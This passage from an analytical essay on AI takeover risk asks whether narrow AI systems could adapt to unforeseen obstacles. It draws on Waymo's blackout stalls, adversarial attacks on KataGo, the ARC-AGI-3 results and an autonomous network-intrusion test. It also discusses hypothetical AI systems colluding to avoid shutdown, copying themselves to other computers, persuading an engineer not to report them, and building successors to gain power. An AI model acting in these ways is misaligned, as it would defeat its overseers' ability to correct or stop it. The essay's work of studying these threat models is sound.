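An attacker trained to exploit a game-playing system can beat it without any change to the rules. If a system that specialised in breaking into networks attempted a takeover, people might likewise be able to beat it at its own speciality rather than resort to couriers. But the attackers in these experiments had advantages that human defenders might lack. They could play as often as they liked against a fixed copy of the system they were attacking, and KataGo's attackers could also see how its network would respond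 to any position. A company whose own system had escaped might still have a copy to practise on, but the system's victims probably would not. They might be able to practise on a similar system instead, since the cyclic attack also worked against Go programs that its attacker had never trained on.

The evidence on altered rules is weaker, because the strategies that Kejriwal and colleagues tested were simple scripts. The Pokémon agents' results with unfamiliar teams bear more directly on the objection. They suggest that performance falls as conditions move away from training, and that varied training reduces the fall. Neither experiment tested the third premise directly. That would require giving a system an obstacle and a way around it that lies outside the system's field, then observing whether the system takes that way.

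It is also unclear how much narrowness caused the failures. KataGo kept losing to the same trick because its network was frozen, and it could usually beat an attack once it had practised against it. A narrow system may keep learning about its own domain. If a hostile one could retrain itself during an attempt, its opponents would have to find new weaknesses faster than it repaired the old ones.

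## How driverless cars and military drones cope with surprises

Games leave out much of what makes the physical world difficult. Nobody can list everything a car might meet on a city street, and a car that gets stuck can't start over. Driverless cars and military drones are specialised systems that already work under these conditions. Hardly anyone tries to defeat the cars, so the drones show how such systems cope when they also face an enemy in war.

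### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in the city. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed the cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes also request confirmation from a remote employee before going, and wait at the intersection for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers came more slowly, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to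 depots.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two for each car in the area, including waits in ordinary traffic. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times.

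A few of these failures had serious effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters on their way to the substation had to move another car to make room for more fire crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency says that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

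### Why help ran short

When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it contacts remote staff, who reply with the safest course of action, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. The staff do not drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that they do not watch the cars continuously and that a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

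A small staff can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes a minute, so that 70 people can answer 4,200 an hour. If 3,000 cars each ask for help about once an hour, the staff can keep up. But if 800 of those cars drive into a blackout and each starts asking every ten minutes, requests rise to 7,000 an hour and a queue forms. Waiting cars don't make new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, by which time the average wait is more than ten minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show how a minor difficulty can overwhelm the staff if about a quarter of the fleet has it at once.

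Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights, so they were not an unforeseen obstacle by the definition used here. The company says the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. It had not prepared for hundreds of cars sending confirmation requests on the same evening. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the system's caution at dark intersections, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

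The precaution against surprises had therefore become an obstacle itself. A human driver would have taken his turn without asking anyone. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, has chosen a different fallback. It told a US senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). That would probably have kept some intersections clear, but engineers still chose that response in advance.

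### Repairs, and the next surprises

Waymo made several changes within six weeks. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now alerts its staff, who can mark a region as blacked out and pass this on to the cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED reports that Waymo would not commit to having its software directly receive the fire department's warnings to avoid an area.

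The cars detected the dark lights, but people worked out what was wrong across the city and decided what to change. This seems to be good evidence for the third premise, though the nature of the repair weakens it. As far as Waymo's account shows, the repair mainly allowed the cars to skip a check and did not require them to learn a new way of crossing an intersection. Waymo also says that it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed help, so some of the cars may have been able to cross all along.

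Later incidents are harder to attribute to caution. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a Waymo car that entered a highway construction zone in May 2026, swerved through the traffic cones and accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane. It passed a truck and workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. The passenger pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway. Waymo recalled the software some weeks later, took its cars off highways while it worked on a fix, and resumed highway driving in late July. An earlier recall dealt with cars that had driven onto flooded roads.

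Waymo prepared for the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, which drew more than 100,000 people, by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre, agreeing to limit where passengers could order cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones. Despite these preparations, its cars blocked intersections. Several ran out of battery power in the traffic, where tow trucks could not reach them, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks.

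Koopman thinks such cases are hard to fix because the cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, and so don't request help. If he is right, remote staff are a good remedy only for difficulties that a car can detect. Failure at the detection stage matters more than the queue in December, because hiring more staff wouldn't help a car that never calls them.

Waymo replies that unusual incidents are becoming rarer relative to the size of its operations, and its recall record gives this some support. It issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Recalls therefore came nearly three times as often, but the fleet had grown more than fivefold since early 2025, to nearly 4,000 cars. Recalls are a crude measure, since one recall can cover a single odd event or a fault in every car. Waymo also says that software developed in one city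 increasingly works in the next without retraining, which would be a real gain in breadth, though only within driving.

Some of these events may not count as surprises. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that marathons and festivals are part of normal weekends in a big city. They are unusual only for the cars. An objector could reasonably reply that this strengthens the case against narrow systems, because people who had never driven near a fireworks display would still know not to drive over a lit firework.

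### Crash rates and calls for help

Despite these problems, Waymo reports that its cars crash less often than human drivers would. Over the 271.3 million miles they had covered without a human driver by the end of June 2026, Waymo says they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive, but human drivers do not report every crash, and Waymo corrects for this in only some of its figures.

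An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

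Over so many miles the cars must have met a huge number of situations they had never seen before, and they got through nearly all of them without hurting anyone. Like the Generals.io agent, they cope well with surprises within the rules. But crash rates are averages, and they leave out failures that aren't crashes, such as a car stopping in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The cars also achieved this record with help from remote staff, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the staff contribute. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how often people help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Waymo's other figures set a rough upper limit. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the staff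 were never idle, that is less than two minutes of help per ride. The cars therefore do almost all of the driving without advice, though a few seconds of advice may decide whether a ride can continue.

Remote workers' advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

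### Marines in a cardboard box

Drivers in San Francisco were not trying to confuse Waymo's cars, but a group of US Marines did try to fool a specialised system that DARPA was developing to detect approaching people. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA's engineers spent six days refining the system while the Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

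All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two giggled as they moved along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of them looked like a person walking. An untrained human guard would have been suspicious of a moving box.

The opponents who beat KataGo had first trained an attacker over a very large number of games, but the marines only had to see what the engineers were teaching the system and then do something else. This changed the rules in the sense used here, because people had always moved upright while the system was learning.

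However, this is an anecdote about a prototype that had only six days of training. A detector trained on millions of varied images might well have spotted the somersaulting marines. The system also could do nothing about a suspicious box except report it. Its failure shows how easily a narrow system can miss a surprise, but it doesn't show what the system would have done after noticing one.

### Drones in Ukraine

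In the war in Ukraine, specialised systems face opponents who keep changing their methods. Pilots steer most small attack drones by watching video sent over a radio link. Both sides jam these links, and the signal often fails just before the drone reaches its target. AI guidance is meant to cover this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks the target and steers towards it even if the link is lost.

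Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The guidance is still very narrow. It does not choose the mission, and it cannot work out why a target has disappeared behind smoke or find another way to reach it.

Jamming is only one of the countermeasures. Engineers on each side moved their drones to new radio frequencies, and the other side built jammers to cover those too. From 2024, both sides increasingly used drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries a signal that jammers cannot affect. Soldiers responded with physical defences, such as nets hung over roads. A net stops a drone the same way whether a pilot, a cable or an AI system is guiding it. The AI system's speciality therefore doesn't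 help against nets, just as a system that specialised in breaking into networks couldn't intercept messages carried by courier.

Countermeasures can appear within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, told Congress that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit about 70 percent of its targets when Ukraine first used it and about 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Excalibur does not use AI, so this is evidence of how fast opponents adapt rather than how well AI copes. But it suggests that a weapon with a fixed method may work for only a short time before informed opponents learn to counter it.

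People do most of the adapting in this contest. A drone that flies into a net is destroyed and learns nothing. Its pilot reports the loss, and engineers change the software or hardware for the next batch. This process is more like the succession of Conficker versions than like improvising. Losing individual drones is tolerable because they are cheap and their operators survive to try again.

### Two readings of the repairs

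The cars and the drones have lasted in a changing world because people keep repairing and redirecting them, as someone who accepts the objection would expect. Without Waymo's engineers, the cars would presumably have stalled again in the next blackout, just as an unchanged copy of KataGo kept losing to the same trick. People who maintain a system can usually also stop it. Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco within about an hour of the surge in requests. A system would need its maintainers most during an attempted takeover, when they would also have the strongest reason to switch it off.

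Repairs also take time. If twenty foreign obstacles each needed a six-week repair, one after another, the repairs would delay an attempt by more than two years. A secret attempt might survive that delay, but an open one would give its opponents that time to prepare.

A critic of the objection would point out that people supplied the help willingly. Nobody had to trick or threaten Waymo's remote staff, who work day and night because the company pays them. Engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine are eager to get their drones past the latest defences. A narrow system that is useful to somebody can therefore count on help from people with broader abilities, and the question of how well it would do alone may concern a situation that hardly ever arises.

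The objector is right that these systems would soon fail in an open world without human help, but as the critic points out, they seldom have to work without it. People give this help for their own purposes, though. Waymo's engineers fix whatever hurts the taxi service, and they would not knowingly help a car block ambulances. Such help therefore doesn't show whether people would also help an AI system gain control.

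This evidence bears only indirectly on takeover, because the cars and drones were doing jobs that people gave them and none was trying to gain control of anything. Waymo built its cars to stop and ask when they are unsure, because an unnecessary stop is usually safer than a wrong move. A hostile system would have no reason to wait for permission, so the stalled cars probably make narrow systems look more helpless than they need be. The crash figures may instead overstate how well such systems would cope during a takeover, since other drivers, pedestrians and the police mostly want a driverless car to reach its destination safely, and few people would cooperate with a system they knew was trying to take over.

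## How well general systems cope with unfamiliar situations

Driverless cars and drones depend on people to handle situations their designers did not prepare them for. The objection assumes that a general system would handle these situations by itself. If general systems could not do so either, a lack of breadth would not explain why narrow systems fail. Large language models are the most general AI systems, so they are the obvious ones to test. In the spring of 2026, the best of them failed almost completely at unfamiliar games that people could solve. By September, one of them was playing those games more efficiently than most people.

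### Games with no stated rules or goal

Chollet, who proposed the grades of generalisation described earlier, also devised a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third test, a collection of turn-based puzzle games. At each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Nobody tells the agent what the objects are, how they behave or what counts as winning. The games avoid language and knowledge of the outside world, so having read a great deal helps little.

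Suppose one action moves a blue square to the left until it reaches a grey line. The player might guess that the line is a wall, discover that the wall disappears when the blue square touches a yellow one, and conclude that the aim is to reach whatever is behind it. Any of these guesses could be wrong, and the player has to revise them while playing. This is similar to detecting, characterising and adapting to a novelty, except that everything in the game is new at the start.

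An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with people who are new to the game. It gets 100 percent only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This penalises blind trial and error, but also people who need more actions than the baseline. Human testers showed that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent.

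### The scores from March to December 2026

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The official scores come from a separate "semi-private" set, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for particular games. ARC Prize runs each model inside a harness, software that gives the model memory and a loop in which to act. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize now also reports scores with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

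| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

The December rows come from the annual results that the foundation released on December 4, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results page also lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, the latter presumably with an adapter. The same page shows that progress in July was faster than the table suggests, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent about two weeks after GPT-5.6.

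GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its actions. From Richens and colleagues' theorem, we would expect a competent agent to have such a model of its environment. Astra also wrote down at least part of its model, which the theorem does not require.

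Many general systems still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Two models released in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, scored about 6 and 3 percent, although both had solved most of the puzzles in the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, which has no interactive games. GPT-5.5 was already a general system by any ordinary standard, yet it scored 0.43 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A system can therefore be competent in many fields and still fail to work out unfamiliar rules. The objection treats these as a single ability, but until recently general systems had much more breadth than skill at working out unfamiliar rules.

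### What a model remembers

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, so OpenAI found it odd that the model scored only 7.8 percent on simple puzzle games. OpenAI found that much of the trouble came from the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, and the model could no longer see its early moves.

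OpenAI changed two settings but kept the same network. One setting preserved the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

GPT-5.6 Sol's network was as frozen as KataGo's, but the model could adapt partly because it could write down what it had learned and reread it before its next move. When the harness removed part of that record, the model lost much of its ability to adapt. KataGo's frozen network was therefore probably less of a handicap than its lack of anywhere else to store lessons about its opponent.

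Results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that memory can matter more than extra reasoning. In the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 98.4 percent at every setting in that range.

The low scores from earlier in the year therefore partly measured forgetfulness. Zeng and colleagues found more evidence of this with a harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. Without retraining any model, they reached about 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they replayed the games that had gone badly, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the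 better score. Anyone designing a harness can also study the public games beforehand.

ARC Prize told The Decoder that it had chosen a generic harness so that it could compare companies' models fairly. That makes sense for ranking models, but the higher scores with better harnesses are more relevant to the objection, because an AI system attempting a takeover would presumably use the best memory it could get, and its record-keeping would count as part of the system. The models themselves had also improved a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra did about eight times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC Prize's standard harness.

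### What the games leave out

Each game is a new task, so ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of whether a system can take on unfamiliar tasks by itself. It tests improvisation less directly than Singh and colleagues' altered computing tasks, because the player has no working plan for the game to disrupt.

ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed, closed-ended mechanics and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It also said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached human-level general intelligence. In the games, an action that opens a door once will open it again under the same conditions, whereas in the real world a bribe that one official accepted may lead to arrest when offered to another. The games also have no opponent who studies the player, and a wasted move only lowers the score.

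It is also unclear how surprising the games still were by September. Developers had known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games, so a success counts for less by Chollet's own stricter standard. But they could hardly have prepared for every hidden game's rules, and working those out quickly is the difficult part.

A system does not have to be general to score well, either. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained from scratch, scored about 36 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That model is far smaller than a large language model and presumably can do little except such puzzles. So although the ARC-AGI scores show that general systems can now adapt to unfamiliar rules, a narrow system can also learn to infer new rules, at least when every task has the same format.

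### A hardened company network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs a test that comes closer to conflict. It builds simulated company networks and observes whether a model can break into them without human help. It built the hardest one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* by the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026). Earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none, so even its designers did not know of a way in.

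The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs it completed, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, but a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.

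The models' methods matter as much as their success rate. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. A tool usually needs building because the existing ones don't work, so this looks like full improvisation, and it is stronger evidence of improvisation than the puzzle games are.

Performance improved quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a much easier simulated attack with 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in the institute's next round of tests. If the steps were independent, the two versions would have succeeded at about 96.3 and 98.4 percent of them. Over a long sequence, a small improvement in recovering from difficulties can therefore double the number of complete successes.

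Other tests show more failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, used scenarios that require a model to plan an attack, adapt and recover when a step goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also asked both models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category.

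### No defenders on the network

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. The defenses were good, but nobody changed them during the attack. The test therefore measured how well the models get past obstacles, not how they would fare against opponents who notice an attack and respond.

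A security team could make a large difference, because an attacker that experiments will often fail, and failures can reveal it. If defenders had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape notice only about 1 percent of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape notice about 20 percent of the time, and one as short as that model's quickest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, about 57 percent. The detection rate is invented, and real defenders might be much better or worse. But the calculation shows that speed matters more when defenders are watching, and that a model that always succeeds on an unmonitored network could then usually fail.

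If a general system realised that defenders had found it, it might change its approach and continue the attempt, while they tried to work out what it would do next. General models have done well in some games with opponents. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed and beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the enemies in those games follow programmed rules. They do not study a player for weeks or train a new strategy to exploit it, as KataGo's attackers did. A language model may have blind spots that only attackers like KataGo's would find.

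The network test also took place within one field, so a narrow system that specialised in computer security might have done as well. A general system's success at breaking into a network does not show that it could deal with defenders who switch to couriers. It would have information about couriers that the specialist lacked, but it would still need some way to reach them.

### How much reassurance is left

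The contrast between narrow and general systems is better supported now than it was at the start of 2026. Waymo's engineers had to reprogram the cars after the blackout, while GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of a series of unfamiliar games without being retrained. KataGo could not attempt those games. An objector can fairly cite this as evidence that breadth, combined with a good memory, gives a system an ability that specialists lack.

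The same evidence makes the objection less comforting. Within about five months of March 2026, the best general systems became able to work out new rules efficiently. In March, a sceptic could still have argued that it hardly mattered whether an AI system was narrow or general, since neither kind could do this. People who take comfort from the limits of narrow systems now have to rely on developers keeping AI narrow, and the leading companies are making it more general.

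A sceptic could still hope that general systems will fail against live opponents, or in attempts that last for months and allow few mistakes. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Zero Energy rules that out. But similar hopes have not lasted long. Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but the two Astra models solved it the first time it tested them.

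## Specialised systems that gain breadth through tools, partners and successors

The objection's conclusion applies to a narrow system acting alone, but few useful AI systems act alone. Engineers connect them to databases, ordinary programs and one another. Several AI systems, tools or people working together and judged as one unit form a composite system, which can do things that none of its parts can do. Critics of the objection therefore argue that a specialised system could gain the breadth it lacks by calling tools, working with partners or building a more capable successor.

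### Calling tools

A language model that is bad at multiplying large numbers can use a calculator. The model writes a request that names the program and the numbers, and the software around it runs the program and adds the answer to the model's input. The model doesn't get better at multiplication. It only needs information that the calculator exists and the ability to use it at the right time and write the request correctly. The same procedure works for a search engine, a payment service or another AI model.

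Tools can make a large difference. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of language models discuss questions before settling on an answer. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, a tool for looking up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Enlarging the groups from three models to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

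But a system can only use a tool if it can send requests to it. A Go program outputs only moves, so it could not use a telephone. People would have to give the program a new kind of output and train it to make calls, which amounts to rebuilding it. The systems that gain most from tools can already read a description of an unfamiliar program and work out what it can be used for.

Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, help AI agents find and use tools and other agents. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

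### Partners with complementary skills

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of AI agents working together on a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to search for market news and company filings, a document specialist to extract the figures, and another agent that can run code to analyse the trends. It then combines the results. None of the agents could have produced the report alone. A much larger network of this kind might become what they call a patchwork AGI, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. They expect costs to encourage such networks, since businesses have little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

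Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already argued that broad ability would come from many bounded services. He compares AI systems with human organisations. A chemical company needs specialists in chemistry, finance, engineering and customer relations, but they can train separately because these fields depend very little on one another. The people who coordinate them need only some of each specialist's knowledge. Drexler notes that specialisation can also arise inside a single AI system. In one translation program, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, which had come to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

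Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closest to the critics' reply. He sees real safety benefits in specialisation. A system that is good at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy seems to him much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer. He also accepts that specialised systems may respond less flexibly when their surroundings change. But he warns that a well-coordinated set of them "can end up acting as a quite general and agentic system", a point he does not develop beyond that sentence.

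Carlsmith's specialists are also broader than the narrow systems the objection is about. He assumes that each can make plans and has "strategic awareness", meaning a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power over people would lead to, which no Go program has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts from even broader systems. It describes how superintelligence might arise from a network of specialised agents, each of which is already an AGI. This literature therefore gives more support to the claim that fairly broad systems could combine into a very broad one than to the claim that narrow systems could.

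### Whether partners would collude

People assemble most groups of AI systems and give them their tasks, so in a takeover the group would have to work against those people. Bengio and colleagues explain how this could happen without anyone programming it. If two AI systems can each reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, cooperating is the rational choice for both. Suppose a company plans to shut down two systems, one specialising in computer networks and the other in persuasion, and both have learned to avoid being shut down. The network specialist could copy them both to other computers, and the persuasion specialist could talk an engineer out of reporting it.

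Drexler is more optimistic, at least about systems that only answer questions. He describes collusion as fragile and thinks developers can readily prevent it. They could give the systems different knowledge and roles, make them compete to find flaws in one another's proposals, and erase their memory of earlier exchanges. If one system then proposed colluding, another might report it.

These precautions seem workable for systems that a single developer runs. They would be much harder to impose on agents that belong to many companies, remember past dealings and exchange messages over the internet. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies envisage billions of such agents.

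But narrowness also makes collusion harder. To seek a partner, a system has to recognise that its problem lies outside its field and that another system could solve it. A program that knew only about computer networks would have no reason to look for one skilled at persuasion. Bengio and colleagues think collusion is particularly likely between copies of one system, because they have the same goals. But copies also have the same gaps in their abilities, and systems with complementary skills may well have different goals.

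### One skill that buys the others

A system might also use one very strong skill to acquire the rest. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Nick Bostrom, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to amplify its own intelligence. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Some superpowers would help a system to get what the others provide. For example, hacking can bring in money and computers, and money can pay for research.

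The reading group's discussion shows a difficulty with using money to gain breadth. One participant worried about an AI system that could only trade shares but came to own a very large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader become that dominant. A system that could only trade could not respond to such a change in the rules. It would also need knowledge of other fields to decide what to buy with its money.

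Skill at AI research is different because it can produce the missing abilities directly. Suppose a system is superhuman at designing and training AI models and knows little else. It could build a persuasive model without being persuasive itself, by gathering examples of persuasive writing, training many models on them, measuring the results and keeping the best. Most failures would waste only computing time, so trial and error would work well. Drexler points out that AI research divides into narrower tasks, such as choosing a network design or a training method, so a collection of specialised services might be able to do it.

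This is probably the most serious form of the reply, but the system would still need data and a great deal of computing power, which people usually supply and can withdraw. Because there are no successful takeovers to train on, it would probably do better to build a general successor than a takeover specialist. It would also have to ensure that the successor pursued the right goals, a problem that human researchers have not solved either. Bengio and colleagues expect improved versions of a system to share its goals if they are built in a way that ensures this. If the system got this wrong, its successor might take over for its own purposes, which would be no better for people.

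It is also unclear how narrow such a researcher could be. It would have to obtain equipment, deal with malfunctions and judge how its models would behave outside the laboratory, which all take some knowledge beyond AI research. If it could retrain itself for any new domain without help, it would be a general system by the definition used here. If it instead built a separate general system, it would still be narrow, and the objector could say that no narrow system had taken over, but the builder's narrowness would not have kept people safe.

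### What chooses the tool

Each of these routes to breadth depends on something that notices an obstacle, works out which skill would get past it and assigns the work. The coordinating agent does this in the financial example, where the job is easy because the steps are familiar. When the obstacle is new, choosing the right skill may be the hardest part of improvising.

Drexler suggests a way to automate the choice. Developers could represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, or vector, arranged so that each task is close to the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness between a task **t** and a service **s** is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

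cosine similarity = (**t** · **s**) / (|**t**| |**s**|)

Suppose a task has the vector (0.8, 0.6), one service has (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the task goes to the first service. Real vectors may contain thousands of numbers, and two random vectors with that many numbers almost always have a similarity close to zero. A task unlike anything the developers prepared for might therefore match no service well, and the program would have to choose a poor match or give up.

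Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering a range of tasks, and such a task as falling into a gap between tiles. He proposes sending the task to a slower and more expensive service that can train a new service for it. If that fails, broader AI research systems would look for a suitable design. But something still has to describe the obstacle before the task can be matched to a service. The message "Order refused" does not show whether the composite system needs a lawyer, an accountant or a different supplier. Breadth seems to matter most at this characterising stage.

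A composite system that could fill any gap in this way could take on new domains by itself, which would make it general. Drexler agrees, writing that a broad, integrated and extensible set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", though he adds that it need not be a single agent with goals of its own. This matters because a takeover requires something that keeps pursuing control when a plan fails, and a collection of services that each finish a bounded task might not include anything that does this. A coordinator that held the goal and reassigned the work after each failure would meet that requirement.

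The critics therefore face a dilemma about the coordinator. If it can deal with new obstacles in any field, the composite system is general and the objector's claim about narrow systems is still true. But the claim is no longer reassuring, because anyone could create the dangerous system by connecting parts that seemed safe separately. If the coordinator follows a fixed routine, the composite system can adapt only as far as the routine allows. Even if each part is excellent at its own job, the system is still brittle where one part hands over to another.

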